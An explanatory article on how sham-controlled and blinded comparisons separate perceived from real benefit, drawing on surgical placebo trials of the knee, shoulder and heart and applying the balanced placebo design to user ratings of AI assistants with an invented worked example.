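# Sham-controlled and blinded comparisons for separating perceived from real benefit

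## What a report of benefit contains, and which comparison isolates each part

Sham-controlled and blinded comparisons are experiments that separate what a treatment or tool does from what people believe it does. In a sham-controlled comparison, one group gets the real version and another gets an imitation that participants can't tell apart from it but that lacks the part that is supposed to help. In a blinded comparison, the participants, the people who assess them, or both don't know which treatment or system was used. Medical researchers developed most of the method. Researchers who study computers have begun to borrow it because people judge software, including AI assistants, partly by what they have been told about it.

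A patient can report lasting relief even after a sham operation. Eutimo Perez Jr. has osteoarthritis, a disease that breaks down the cartilage in the joints. He was in the sham group of a trial of arthroscopic surgery, in which a surgeon uses a thin viewing scope to scrape or flush out damaged cartilage. The doctors gave him anaesthesia, cut the skin so that it looked as though a scope had gone in, and did almost nothing else. In ABC News' *Knee Surgery No Better Than Placebo*, he rated his earlier knee pain "worse than 10" on a scale of zero to 10 and said that it was gone. He had been free of it for more than two years, since the trial.

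The scraping and flushing cannot have helped Perez, since he had neither. His report does not establish that belief helped him either, though he credited it ("It's a mental thing") and most readers would probably agree. His knee might have improved if he had stayed at home, and nobody can check, because the same man cannot both have the procedure and go without it.

### The parts of a reported improvement

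At least five things can raise the score a patient or user gives, and the treatment's or product's makers want to measure only one of them.

The first part is the natural course, the change that would have happened with no treatment or tool. Headaches, colds and most bouts of back pain end by themselves, and chronic complaints go up and down. Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2009), in *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials*, point out that patients tend to seek help, and to enter trials, when their symptoms are at their worst. This produces regression to the mean, the tendency of people selected at an extreme moment to score closer to average later, even if nothing has healed. Suppose, in an invented example, that a group's pain averages 5 out of 10 over the months, and that scores taken a month apart correlate at 0.5. If the relation between the two scores is linear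 and the average and spread don't change, people who score x today will average 5 + 0.5 × (x − 5) next month. If a trial admits only people who score 8, they will therefore average 6.5 a month later, an improvement of 1.5 points that results from the admission rule.

Investigators can remove much of this by waiting before they randomise patients. Krogsbøll and colleagues set aside four trials of high blood pressure because the readings hardly moved from baseline in any group. Three of them had observed patients for four to eight weeks before randomising them, and the extreme readings had settled by then. Software users' results can also improve without any help from the software. Someone who tries a new assistant after an unusually bad week will probably have a better week next, and people get faster at a task by repeating it.

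Expectation is the part of a change that comes from what a person has been led to expect. Benedetti (2025), in *The concept of placebo/nocebo response and effect*, describes two main routes. Expecting relief may lower anxiety or engage the brain's reward networks, and a patient who has often taken a working pill may respond, through conditioning, to its shape and colour alone. Benedetti also distinguishes the placebo response, which is the whole improvement in people who got a placebo, natural course included, from the placebo effect, which is only the psychological part of that improvement. Krogsbøll and colleagues searched the *BMJ*'s website for "placebo effect" and found the two conflated in 90% of the articles.

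People may also report a benefit they do not perceive, out of politeness toward the investigator. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for cues in a study that reveal what the investigator hopes to find. *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) measured the effect of such cues in 450 short interviews in Bangalore. An interviewer played the same video clip on two identical phones and mentioned that one used her new player. Respondents were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer the interviewer's phone as the other. With auto rickshaw drivers and a foreign interviewer who needed a translator, the ratio rose to five.

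That could be expectation rather than politeness, since the script called the player new as well as hers. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) found in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes* that the word "new" alone shifted preferences between functionally identical mice, keyboards, search engines and chatbots, with up to 77% of participants choosing the version labelled new. Two details of the Bangalore study still point to politeness. The drivers' answers changed with the interviewer even though the wording stayed the same, and the drivers still preferred the foreign interviewer's clip after the researchers had made it obviously worse.

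Presentation covers length, formatting, tone, confidence and flattery, but not whether the content is correct or useful. In a clinic it would include the doctor's manner and time spent with the patient. For software, *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) cites work in which an added animation raised people's ratings of a system's performance even where the system did no better, or did worse, than the version without it. Unlike a name or a promise, presentation is part of the output, so hiding the name does not remove it.

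What remains is the specific effect, the part due to the drug, the cut or the quality of the answer. The whole can then be written as a sum:

Reported improvement = natural course (N) + expectation (E) + politeness (D) + presentation (P) + specific effect (S)

Statisticians usually use fewer terms. *When does the placebo effect have an impact on network meta-analysis results?* divides the response to a treatment into three parts: the placebo effect, other non-specific effects such as the natural course of the condition, and the true treatment effect. The longer list is more useful here because different comparisons remove different terms.

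Writing the parts as a sum assumes what researchers call additivity, meaning that each part has the same size regardless of the others. For example, a drug would add two points of relief whether or not the patient knew about it, and a hopeful description of a system would add one point whether the system was good or bad. If additivity holds, an investigator can find any part by subtracting one group's average from another's. If it doesn't, the difference depends on the conditions in which the investigator measured it.

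### What each comparison estimates

| Comparison | What remains after subtraction | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Before against after, in one group | N + E + D + P + S | Nothing cancels |
| Untreated against sham | E + D + P | Untreated people know that they got nothing |
| Sham against real | S | A faithful imitation, intact blinding, additivity |
| Same system under two descriptions | E + D | People believe the descriptions |
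| Two systems under one description | Differences in S and in P | The answers do not reveal their source |

In the second and third rows, random assignment gives the groups the same natural course on average, so N cancels when one group's average is subtracted from the other's. The before-and-after comparison, which includes testimonials as the case with one participant, has no second group and so cannot remove N this way.

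Krogsbøll and colleagues quantified the first three rows. They pooled 37 trials that had randomised people to no treatment, a placebo or an active treatment, covering 2,900 patients and eight conditions, including insomnia and phobia. They expressed changes in standard deviations, a measure of the spread between patients. Untreated patients improved by 0.24, placebo patients by 0.44 and treated patients by 1.01. Nearly half of the treated patients' improvement was therefore not due to the treatment itself, since 0.24 (24%) was natural course and a further 0.20 (20%) came with the placebo. The remaining 0.57 was the effect of the treatment.

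The results behind these averages varied by condition. Untreated insomnia did not improve, while in nausea the natural course accounted for 45% of the treated patients' improvement. Most of the treatments were psychological or physical, and only five trials tested drugs. Krogsbøll and colleagues were surprised at how well the active treatments did, given that many were unconventional, and suspected that failed blinding and poorly concealed assignment had inflated the last figure.

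The middle figure is the least reliable, because patients who receive nothing know it. *Are Treatments More Effective than Placebos?* (Howick, Friedemann and colleagues, 2013) compared the gap between placebo and nothing with the gap between treatment and placebo within the same three-armed trials, and any such comparison has this problem. Patients on a placebo may exaggerate their improvement to please their doctors, and untreated patients may mark themselves down because they feel deprived, both of which widen the gap between placebo and nothing. *Interaction between drug and placebo effects* (Hammami, Al-Gaai and colleagues, 2010) notes that people in a trial know they have only an even chance of getting the real drug, so they probably expect less than patients whose doctors prescribe it, which narrows the gap. It is not obvious which error is larger.

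Surgery mostly lacks the figure. Probst, Grummich and colleagues (2016), in *Placebo-Controlled Trials in Surgery*, found ten trials with a strict sham operation, including the knee trials led by Bruce Moseley, the surgeon who ran the study Perez joined. None of the ten had an untreated group. Moseley's sham group shows that scraping and flushing the knee added nothing to the rest of the experience, but without an untreated group, it cannot show how much of the patients' relief came from belief and how much would have come anyway. The trial therefore did not test Perez's own explanation, which may still be right.

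The last two rows of the table matter most for AI systems, where a true sham is often hard to build. If people get one system under two descriptions, any difference in reported benefit must come from the wording. Giving them two systems under one description instead isolates the effect of the answers, though substance and style remain combined unless the analysis also adjusts for style. The usual user study varies both system and description by comparing a new system, which the researchers introduce as new, with a familiar baseline, so E, D, P and S all differ at once. Kosch and colleagues searched the main computing library for studies that dealt with placebo effects and ended up with 27, only four of which had compared a working system with a sham one.

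### Who can be blinded

Four kinds of people can bias a result if they know who received which treatment. A study may blind only some of them, and readers cannot tell which ones from the term "double-blind".

The participant is the obvious person to blind, since expectation and politeness both depend on what the participant believes. The provider is the person who delivers the treatment, such as a surgeon, a therapist, or whoever introduces a new assistant to its users. Surgeons know whether they have operated. *Optimizing Expectations via Mobile Apps* makes the same point about clinicians who deliberately raise a patient's hopes as a treatment in its own right. They know which patients they are encouraging, and may be warmer to them in other ways. The usual solution is to have the treatment delivered by someone or something with no information about the assignment.

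The assessor records the outcome. When participants score their own outcomes, they are also the assessors, so the assessment is blinded only if they are. When a second person or another model does the grading, investigators can often blind that grader even if the user is not blinded. Blinding the analyst is easy to forget, but an analyst who knows which group is which can favour one side in many small ways when deciding whom to exclude or which outcome to feature. Labelling the groups A and B until those decisions are final prevents this with almost no extra work.

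In a pain experiment reported in *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects*, Lund, Vase and colleagues (2014) injected salt solution into volunteers' jaw muscles, with or without the local anaesthetic lidocaine. A nurse with no other role in the experiment prepared identical-looking vials. The investigator who gave the injections knew what she was telling each volunteer but not what the syringe held. The list of assignments stayed sealed until the last volunteer had finished and the database was closed.

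Blinding can also end partway through a trial. Probst and colleagues reviewed one surgical trial of paring foot calluses in people with rheumatoid arthritis. Patients did not know their group when they rated their pain on the day of treatment, but they knew it by the second rating four weeks later.

### Told and given: the balanced placebo design

A sham-controlled trial varies the treatment people get while telling them all the same thing. An experiment with two descriptions gives everyone the same treatment but varies what they are told. The balanced placebo design varies both, which gives four groups: told drug and given drug, told drug and given placebo, told placebo and given drug, and told placebo and given placebo. It is the only one of the three designs that can test whether the effects of the treatment and the description are additive, rather than just assume it.

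Miller's *Loss of Control Drinking In Alcoholics* (1995) credits the design to a 1973 experiment by Alan Marlatt, Barbara Demming and John Reid, though the idea of separately varying what people are told and what they drink may be older. The accepted view then was that alcohol itself, once in the body, made alcoholics lose control. Marlatt's team disguised the alcohol so that some people drank it unknowingly and others wrongly believed they were drinking it. Participants thought they were rating the taste of three drinks, while the experimenters measured how much they drank. Among both alcoholics and social drinkers, the amount depended on whether they believed the drinks contained alcohol, not on whether they did. By Miller's account, dozens of later studies found that belief caused many of alcohol's social effects, such as aggression and anxiety, while alcohol itself caused most of the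 impairment in movement and memory.

Hammami and colleagues found a similar split with caffeine. They randomised 180 healthy adults to caffeine or placebo capsules, and each person took the same capsules twice, two days apart, once from a bottle labelled "caffeine" and once from a bottle labelled "placebo". Over four hours, caffeine alone raised self-rated energy by 20.8 units (millimetres on a rating line, multiplied by hours), and the label alone raised it by 16.6. Caffeine raised systolic blood pressure by 28.4 units on a separate scale, but the label's effect of 1.2 units was indistinguishable from zero. A label can therefore change what people report without detectably changing a physical measurement.

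If the two effects on energy added up, caffeine described as caffeine should have raised energy by 37.4, but it raised it by 29.5. Hammami and colleagues interpret this as an interaction, in which each effect is smaller when the other is present. The confidence intervals are wide and overlap heavily, so the caffeine result is only suggestive.

Lund and colleagues tested whether the effects of words and drug add up in a pain experiment, and 46 volunteers completed all four conditions. Pain relief, measured as the area under a curve of continuous ratings, was 1,626 for the words "potent pain killer" with no drug and 4,653 for the hidden drug, which sum to 6,279. The words and drug together gave only 5,455. A sham-controlled trial, in which everyone expects a painkiller, would subtract the placebo result from the drug result and get 5,455 − 1,626 = 3,829, which understates the hidden drug's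 effect by about 18%.

The test of additivity only just reached significance (P = 0.049), and part of the shortfall may be a ceiling effect, since pain that is already low has little room to fall. Patients in real trials are also told that they may get a placebo, whereas these volunteers were given an unqualified promise. In *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response*, Enck, Klosterhalfen and Zipfel (2011) give another reason to doubt additivity in drug trials: some patients can tell from side effects what they are taking, which raises hopes in one group and lowers them in the other. On this evidence, additivity seems a usable first approximation that investigators should check where practical.

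This check requires investigators to lie to two of the four groups. In an ordinary double-blind trial, they truthfully tell everyone that they will get either the drug or a placebo. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, argue that this difference is a moral one and that it remains even if investigators explain the deception afterwards. They propose authorised deception, in which the consent form states that the investigators have misdescribed some aspects of the study and will explain them at the end. Enck and colleagues also note that sceptical participants, especially medical students, may wonder why anyone is telling them what they have taken, and the investigators then need a believable cover story.

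### A worked example with two models

The same four cells work for AI systems. Four groups of users rate an assistant out of 10. Two groups use a strong model and two use a weak one. In each pair, one group is told that the model is the company's flagship and the other that it is an old version. The figures below are invented.

| | Told "flagship" | Told "old" | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
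| Given the strong model | 8.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Given the weak model | 7.4 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| Effect of the system | 0.6 | 0.6 | |

In an open comparison each model appears under its true label, so the comparison is between the top left cell and the bottom right one, a gap of 8.0 − 6.4 = 1.6. Switching only the label to the flagship's adds 1.0 with either model, and switching only the model to the stronger one adds 0.6 under either label. More than half of the flagship's apparent lead therefore comes from its name. The weak model under the flagship label even scores higher than the strong model under the old one, 7.4 to 7.0.

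An investigator can quickly check for interaction by adding the two cells on one diagonal and subtracting the two on the other: 8.0 + 6.4 − 7.0 − 7.4 = 0. The effects are additive here, so the investigator can use either row or either column.

If people who expect a flagship and get the weak model feel let down, they might rate it 6.0 instead of 7.4, while the other three cells stay the same. Kosch and colleagues describe a video game study with a similar result, in which favourable advance ratings raised players' own scores when the game lived up to them and sharply lowered those scores when it did not. The diagonal test now gives 8.0 + 6.4 − 7.0 − 6.0 = 1.4. The flagship label still adds 1.0 to the strong model's rating, but it takes 0.4 from the weak model's. Replacing the weak model with the strong one raises the rating by 2.0 under the flagship label and by 0.6 under the old one.

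The open comparison still shows 1.6, since neither of its two cells has changed. The averages don't reveal the problem either. The average label effect is now 0.3 and the average system effect is 1.3, which again sum to 1.6, as they must in any table of this shape. An investigator who blinded users by calling both models "flagship" would report a difference of 2.0, and one who called both "old" would report 0.6, though both blinded comparisons would be sound. An honest report gives the value in each cell and states which description users saw.

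Blinding can't show whether an advantage of 0.6 points is large enough to matter. That depends on the minimal important difference, the smallest difference on a scale that people would notice or care about. The strong model's advantage under the old label would meet a threshold of half a point but not one of a full point, however many ratings the study collected. A large enough study can detect a difference of almost any size. Krogsbøll and colleagues give a medical example from their earlier review of acupuncture, where real needling beat the sham by a margin that seemed too small to matter to patients. The threshold has to come from the people who use the scale, and investigators should set it before they see the results.

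## Building a sham operation: how surgical trials do it and what they found

A placebo pill only has to look and taste like the drug, but an operation gives patients far more to notice, including the anaesthetic, the surgeon's requests for instruments, the noise of the equipment, the time it takes and the wound. The knee trial that Eutimo Perez joined shows how investigators can imitate nearly all of this. When *A Controlled Trial of Arthroscopic Surgery for Osteoarthritis of the Knee* (Moseley, O'Malley and colleagues, 2002) appeared, US surgeons were performing more than 650,000 such procedures a year at about $5,000 each. In studies without a control group, about half the patients had reported less pain, but it was unclear how the surgery could have relieved it.

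### Moseley's knee trial, step by step

The team recruited patients aged 75 or under at a veterans' hospital in Houston from 1995 to 1998. All still had at least moderate pain from knee arthritis after six months of maximal medical treatment. Each had to write in their chart that they might get only placebo surgery, and that this surgery "will not benefit my knee arthritis".

The team then randomised 180 patients to three groups. For the 61 in the lavage group, the surgeon flushed the joint with at least ten litres of fluid. He left the tissue alone unless he found a badly unstable tear in the meniscus, the pad of cartilage between the bones of the knee. For the 59 in the débridement group, he flushed the joint the same way, shaved rough cartilage and trimmed any torn meniscus. The other 60 had the sham operation.

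The surgeon received each patient's assignment in a sealed, numbered envelope only after the patient was in the operating suite. He therefore could not prepare patients differently beforehand based on their assignments, or steer those with more promising knees towards the real operation.

If the envelope contained a sham assignment, the surgeon made three one-centimetre cuts in the skin. He asked for all the usual instruments, moved the knee as though the scope were inside it, and splashed salt water to imitate the sound of flushing. No instrument entered the joint. The patient stayed in the room for as long as a débridement would have taken. Most of these steps were precautions, since sham patients had received a tranquilliser and an opioid and might have remembered nothing.

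The patients spent that night in hospital, where the nurses did not know which procedure each patient had received. All three groups got the same walking aids, exercise programme and painkillers. They also used similar amounts of painkillers over the next two years, so heavier use in one group cannot have hidden a difference in pain. Staff who did not know the assignments measured the outcomes at seven points after the procedure, without the surgeon's involvement.

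| Average score (higher is worse) | Sham | Lavage | Débridement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee pain at one year, 0 to 100 | 48.9 | 54.8 | 51.7 |
| Knee pain at two years, 0 to 100 | 51.6 | 53.7 | 51.4 |
| Timed test before the procedure, seconds | 48.5 | 50.0 | 52.1 |
| Timed test at two weeks, seconds | 48.3 | 53.0 | 56.0 |
| Timed test at one year, seconds | 45.6 | 50.4 | 52.5 |
| Timed test at two years, seconds | 47.7 | 53.2 | 52.6 |

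At two years, the largest gap in knee pain between any two groups was 2.3 points. Moseley and colleagues put the minimal important difference at 13.5.

For the timed test, patients walked 30 metres and climbed up and down a flight of stairs as fast as they could. The débridement group was slower than the sham group by 7.7 seconds at two weeks and 6.9 seconds at one year, and both differences were statistically significant. However, the débridement group had already been 3.6 seconds slower before surgery. Subtracting that difference leaves 4.1 and 3.3 seconds, a little under the 4.5 seconds that the team treated as important. Moseley and colleagues say that analysing changes from baseline gave the same results, though they also made many comparisons without correcting for the number. The test provides no evidence that débridement made people faster and fairly weak evidence that it made them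 slower.

Perez, whose pain disappeared, was not typical of the sham group. The group's average score on a 0-to-100 scale of general arthritis pain fell from 59.5 before the procedure to 47.9 at two weeks, then rose to 52.5 at two years. The lasting improvement was about seven points, less than the ten the team had defined as the minimal important difference for that scale. Moseley and colleagues wrote that the trial showed the great potential of a placebo effect in surgery, but conceded that the natural course of the condition might account for all of the improvement. Judging by their figures, the typical patient in each of the three groups still seemed to be in considerable pain.

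The trial has several weaknesses. One surgeon did every operation. He had ten years' experience and looked after a professional basketball team, so poor technique is unlikely to explain the result, but one surgeon's results may not apply to others. More than nine in ten patients were men. Of the 324 eligible people, 144 (44%) declined to take part, which the investigators attributed to the one-in-three chance of a sham. Those who accepted may have been unusually sure that surgery would help. That would not directly favour surgery or sham, but it could have increased the improvement in all three groups and, if the effects of expectation and surgery don't simply add up, left less room for surgery to produce further improvement.

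The anaesthesia also differed. Patients who had real surgery were fully anaesthetised with a breathing tube, while sham patients were sedated and breathed for themselves. Patients could have noticed this, but those in the sham group were no more likely than the others to guess that they had had a placebo. The lack of an untreated group is a more serious limitation, and a later trial of shoulder surgery included one.

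### Tied arteries and bladeless shavers

Sham surgery had already discredited one popular operation by then, a treatment for angina, the chest pain that comes on when the heart muscle gets too little blood. The internal mammary arteries run down the inside of the chest wall and connect through small branches with the arteries of the heart. Surgeons reasoned that tying off the mammary arteries would push more blood towards the heart. *The Human Coronary Collateral Circulation, Its Extracardiac Anastomoses and Their Therapeutic Promotion* traces the operation to 1939 and describes a burst of trials in the late 1950s, including an uncontrolled one in which patients' symptoms consistently improved.

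In *An Evaluation of Internal-Mammary-Artery Ligation by a Double-Blind Technic*, Cobb, Thomas and colleagues (1959) tied the internal mammary arteries of eight patients and gave nine others only a skin incision under local anaesthetic. *Placebo in Surgical Research* (Hostiuc, Rentea and colleagues, 2016) reports that five patients in each group felt significantly better. Only two patients did better on an exercise test, and both had had the sham operation. The doctors had not told any of the 17 patients that they were in a controlled trial, so they had no reason to suspect a sham.

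One patient improved so much after a sham operation that an uncontrolled report of his case might have convinced readers the operation worked. *Strengthening the ethical assessment of placebo-controlled surgical trials* recounts the case, which Henry Beecher, an early writer on placebos, described in 1961. The patient could exercise for ten minutes instead of four, and his electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) no longer showed the signs of strain it had shown before. A single patient's objective measurements can therefore improve after a sham operation too, whether because of the sham or because the disease happened to ease.

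Dimond, Kittle and Crockett reported a similar trial in 1960, in *Comparison of Internal Mammary Artery Ligation and Sham Operation for Angina Pectoris*. The surgeon exposed the arteries of all 18 patients but tied them in only 13. Neither the patients nor the cardiologists who followed them knew whose arteries had been tied. All 18 felt better immediately, and 15 stayed better, including all five sham patients. One of those five had been taking fifteen tablets of nitroglycerin, a drug for angina attacks, every day, but took perhaps one a week after the operation and reported being cured. Another sham patient said he had felt the difference the moment the surgeon tied off the arteries.

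The cardiologists also had the patients exercise until their angina came on, and recorded 156 electrocardiograms. Of the 15 patients with lasting relief, 13 still had an abnormal tracing after about as much exertion as before. A third sham patient told his doctor at six weeks that he felt much better, and died suddenly the next day after moderate exertion. Dimond and colleagues concluded that less angina was not by itself a reliable sign that the operation protected anyone. With five sham patients, they could have missed a moderate benefit from tying the arteries. But they did show that patients could report just as much improvement without having their arteries tied, and such reports were most of the evidence for the operation.

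Sham operations remained rare for decades. Wartolowska, Beard and Carr (2017), in *The use of placebos in controlled trials of surgical interventions*, count 19 placebo-controlled surgical trials in the second half of the twentieth century and 66 in the first 15 years of the twenty-first. The spread of keyhole surgery helped increase the number, because a scope leaves only a small wound, or none, for investigators to copy.

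Trial teams also got better at imitating the details of the real procedure. In trials of vertebroplasty, in which a doctor injects cement into a fractured bone of the spine, staff opened a container of cement during the sham so that the room would smell as it does in the real procedure. In one trial of a stomach balloon for obesity, the operator handled the scope to create a feeling of resistance in the stomach. Some teams even blinded the surgeon. In trials of implants for sleep apnoea, the manufacturer supplied delivery devices with or without the implant inside, and surgeons could not tell which they had used. For a heat treatment of spinal discs, the surgeon placed the catheter, then left a technician to switch on the energy or leave it off.

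A sham can closely imitate the real operation when the research question seems important enough. Hostiuc and colleagues describe a trial in which surgeons transplanted fetal tissue into the brains of people with Parkinson's disease. In the sham operation, they drilled holes in the skull but stopped short of the membrane around the brain. Patients under 60 who received the tissue improved significantly, but five transplant patients later developed abnormal movements.

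A trial tests only what its sham leaves out. Moseley's surgeon never entered the joint, so the trial tested everything that happens inside it. Many later investigators insert the scope, look around and stop, which imitates the operation more closely but tests less of it. Moseley and colleagues cite an earlier knee trial that went further, flushing some joints with 3,000 millilitres of fluid and the rest with 250. Both groups reported improvement. Without a sham that left the joint dry, nobody could tell whether the small rinse had worked as well as the large one or neither had done anything.

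### A torn meniscus, ten years on

The Finnish FIDELITY trial tested partial meniscectomy, in which the surgeon trims away the damaged part of a meniscus. The patients were middle-aged or older and had a tear caused by wear, with no established osteoarthritis on X-ray. Wartolowska and colleagues write that surgeons giving the sham asked for the instruments, used suction, and pressed a motorised shaver with no blade firmly against the kneecap so that a patient who was awake would feel the vibration.

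The ten-year results came out in April 2026 as a research letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. HealthDay (2026) reports that 133 of the 146 randomised patients completed the follow-up. The average differences (surgery minus sham) were −9.4 points on a questionnaire about meniscal symptoms, −5.1 on a general knee score and 0.86 on pain after exercise. Higher scores are better on the first two measures and worse on the third, so all three differences slightly favoured the sham. X-rays showed that osteoarthritis had progressed in 81% of the surgery group and 70% of the sham group. In the surgery group, 12% had gone on to have a knee replacement or an operation to realign the shin bone, compared with 4% in the sham group.

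In *Arthroscopic Partial Meniscectomy Provided No Benefit Over Placebo Surgery*, an interview with one of the investigators, Järvinen (2026) interprets these figures as randomised evidence that the operation may do harm. The figures all point the same way, and removing meniscus could plausibly wear out a knee, but the numbers are small. The 12% and 4% represent roughly eight and three people. If everyone who completed the follow-up had an X-ray, the 11-point gap in progression has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The evidence that surgery did not help is considerably stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

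The British Association for Surgery of the Knee objected on the day the letter appeared, mainly to the press coverage. BASK (2026) accepted that surgeons should not offer meniscectomy as a first treatment for tears caused by wear, and said it had held that position since at least 2019. It complained that readers would apply the result to patients the trial had excluded, such as those who tore a meniscus in an accident or whose knees truly lock. It added that surgeons can often stitch a torn meniscus in a younger patient instead of removing part of it, and that no trial of this kind has tested repair.

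BASK also raised a doubt about the patients who did take part. When surgeons looked inside the knees, they found worn cartilage in 67 to 80% of them, even though the X-rays had seemed clear. Trimming the meniscus might never have had much chance of helping such joints. This is a fair point about how the operation is supposed to work, but it is less useful for deciding whom to operate on, because the surgeon would see the same clear X-ray.

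In a letter to *The Guardian*, BASK added that the results had appeared as correspondence, without rigorous peer review. This seems the weakest objection, because BASK itself accepts in its statement that the trial is legitimate and important, and randomised trials with shorter follow-up had already produced the same result.

Järvinen disputes that accidental tears are different. He cites two randomised trials and a large cohort study in which meniscectomy had no meaningful advantage over structured exercise, even in younger patients or those whose symptoms had started suddenly. Patients in such comparisons know whether they have had surgery, and higher hopes for surgery would normally make its results look better, so the lack of an advantage is more striking. But exercise may itself work, so surgery could be no better than exercise and still have an effect. The studies also don't address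 BASK's point about repair.

### Two shoulder trials with an unblinded group

Surgeons treat one common kind of shoulder pain by shaving away bone and soft tissue under the acromion, the bony tip of the shoulder blade. They call this decompression, on the theory that the bone presses on the tendons below it. Two trials compared decompression with a sham operation and also included a group who knew they had not been operated on. Comparing the sham group with this third group gives a rare estimate of what being operated on adds.

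In the FIMPACT trial, three Finnish hospitals enrolled 210 patients from 2005 onwards. The first randomisation assigned a third to exercise therapy, with 15 physiotherapist visits. The rest went to theatre, where the surgeon inspected the shoulder through a scope under general anaesthetic. If nothing else needed treatment, a second randomisation determined whether the surgeon carried on with the decompression or stopped. Patients in both surgical groups stayed in theatre for as long as a decompression would take, and the physiotherapist who advised them afterwards did not know which procedure they had received.

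*Arthroscopic subacromial decompression versus placebo surgery for subacromial pain syndrome* (Kanto, Bäck and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial's ten-year results. On a 100-point scale, decompression patients had 1.5 points less pain at rest than sham patients and 3.2 points less when moving the arm. Compared with exercise patients, they had 4.0 points less pain at rest and 9.4 points less when moving the arm. None of these differences was statistically significant, and none reached the trial's minimal important difference of 15 points.

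The choice of control still affects how firmly the trial rules out a useful benefit. For pain on movement, the 95% confidence interval compared with the sham runs from 13.0 points in favour of decompression to 6.5 points against it, which excludes a 15-point benefit. Compared with exercise, it runs from 19.0 points in favour to 0.3 against, so a surgeon with only this unblinded comparison could reasonably have argued that an important benefit was still possible.

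Patients' faith in surgery may explain part of the larger gap, but chance could also have produced it. The two operated groups also excluded anyone in whom the scope revealed another problem, while the exercise group was not examined with a scope. The pattern was less clear at five years. *Subacromial decompression versus diagnostic arthroscopy for shoulder impingement* reports that decompression then led the sham by 8.0 points on movement, nearly as much as it led exercise at ten years.

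Some patients also changed treatment. In the sham group, 15 of the 63 patients asked to be told which procedure they had received, and 13 of them then had another operation. In the decompression group, eight of the 59 asked, and four of them had another operation. Nineteen of the 71 exercise patients had surgery. Kanto and colleagues reanalysed the data by the treatment people actually received, and decompression still did no better than the sham.

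All three groups improved greatly. Pain on movement, which started above 70 points, fell by 57.0 points with decompression, 54.9 with the sham and 48.8 with exercise. A surgeon who saw only the decompression patients would reasonably think the operation was a great success.

Unlike Moseley's trial and FIMPACT, the British CSAW trial had a group that received no treatment. Beard, Rees and colleagues (2018), in *Arthroscopic subacromial decompression for subacromial shoulder pain (CSAW)*, randomised 313 patients. For the sham, the surgeon inspected and rinsed the joint through a scope and made an extra cut in the skin where the shaving instruments would have gone in. Untreated patients had one appointment with a specialist after three months. The outcome was the Oxford Shoulder Score, a questionnaire about pain and function.

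| Oxford Shoulder Score (0 to 48, higher is better) | Before | Six months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decompression | 25.2 | 32.7 | 38.2 |
| Sham (scope only) | 26.7 | 34.2 | 38.4 |
| No treatment | 25.5 | 29.4 | 34.3 |

At six months, both operated groups had gained 7.5 points and the untreated group 3.9. Slightly more than half of the improvement after surgery would therefore have come without it, and the rest did not depend on removing bone. After adjusting for differences between the groups at the start, Beard and colleagues found that decompression scored 1.3 points lower than the sham, a gap that chance could explain. Decompression beat no treatment by 2.8 points and the sham beat it by 4.2. Both differences were smaller than the 4.5 points that the team had set as worthwhile.

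Belief in the operation may explain only part of that advantage over no treatment. Both operated groups also had one to four sessions of physiotherapy, and the untreated group had none. Rinsing the joint might also have an effect, and the untreated patients knew they had missed out on surgery.

Many patients also hadn't received their assigned treatment by six months (23% of the decompression group, 42% of the sham group and 12% of the untreated group), in some cases because they got better while waiting for surgery. Among those who had, decompression beat no treatment by 4.6 points and the sham beat no treatment by 5.3, both just above the threshold. People who stick to their assignment may differ from those who don't, so this analysis loses some of the protection of randomisation. It leaves some doubt about whether having either operation helps enough to matter, but it doesn't support decompression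 itself, which was 0.7 points behind the sham.

### Stents: a sham trial that favoured the procedure

Decades after the Cobb and Dimond trials, cardiologists again used a sham procedure to test a treatment for angina. The modern treatment was percutaneous coronary intervention, in which a cardiologist threads a thin tube through an artery to the heart and opens a narrowed vessel, usually leaving a small mesh tube called a stent to hold it open. It can save lives during a heart attack. In people with stable angina, the usual aim is to relieve symptoms, and the evidence that it did so had come from trials in which patients knew whether they had received it.

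The first blinded trial, ORBITA, came out in 2018. *The Placebo-Controlled Effect of Percutaneous Coronary Intervention on Exercise Induced Changes* describes how the investigators gave patients six weeks of intensive drug treatment, randomised 105 to the procedure and 95 to a placebo version, and six weeks later measured how much longer each could exercise. The procedure had no clear advantage in exercise time or in how often patients had angina. *A Narrative Review of Revascularization in Chronic Coronary Syndrome/Disease* notes that ultrasound scans of the heart under stress did show that the procedure improved the blood supply.

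Critics pointed to the drugs that ORBITA patients were taking. *Long-acting nitrate use before and after revascularization to evaluate angina* reports that patients in the trial were on about three angina drugs each by randomisation, more than many patients take in practice. People whose drugs already control their angina have little angina left for a stent to relieve.

The same research programme tested that explanation in ORBITA-2, a trial at 14 British hospitals. Rajkumar, Foley and colleagues (2023, *A Placebo-controlled Trial of Percutaneous Coronary Intervention for Stable Angina*) took patients off their angina drugs and had them record their symptoms daily on a phone. The trial randomised only patients who had at least one attack in two weeks and whose tests showed that a narrowed artery was restricting blood flow.

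In the catheter laboratory, patients listened to music through headphones. Staff sedated them until they no longer responded to speech or touch, and only then randomised them, 151 to the procedure and 150 to the placebo. Those in the placebo group stayed sedated for at least another 15 minutes without any further intervention. The operator and the research staff in the room had no more contact with them, and the staff who took over did not know the assignments.

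Twelve weeks later, the average angina score was 2.9 after the procedure and 5.6 after the placebo. The score combined the number of attacks with the amount of medication, and higher was worse. The procedure group had about 0.3 attacks a day and the placebo group 0.7. The procedure also added 59.5 seconds to treadmill exercise time (confidence interval 16 to 103). The scans again showed a clear improvement in blood supply, and this time the patients' symptoms improved too.

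By then, patients in both groups could guess their assignment somewhat better than chance, which may have inflated the difference a little. Their better guessing may equally have been a result of the procedure working, since a patient whose angina has gone has good reason to think he got the stent.

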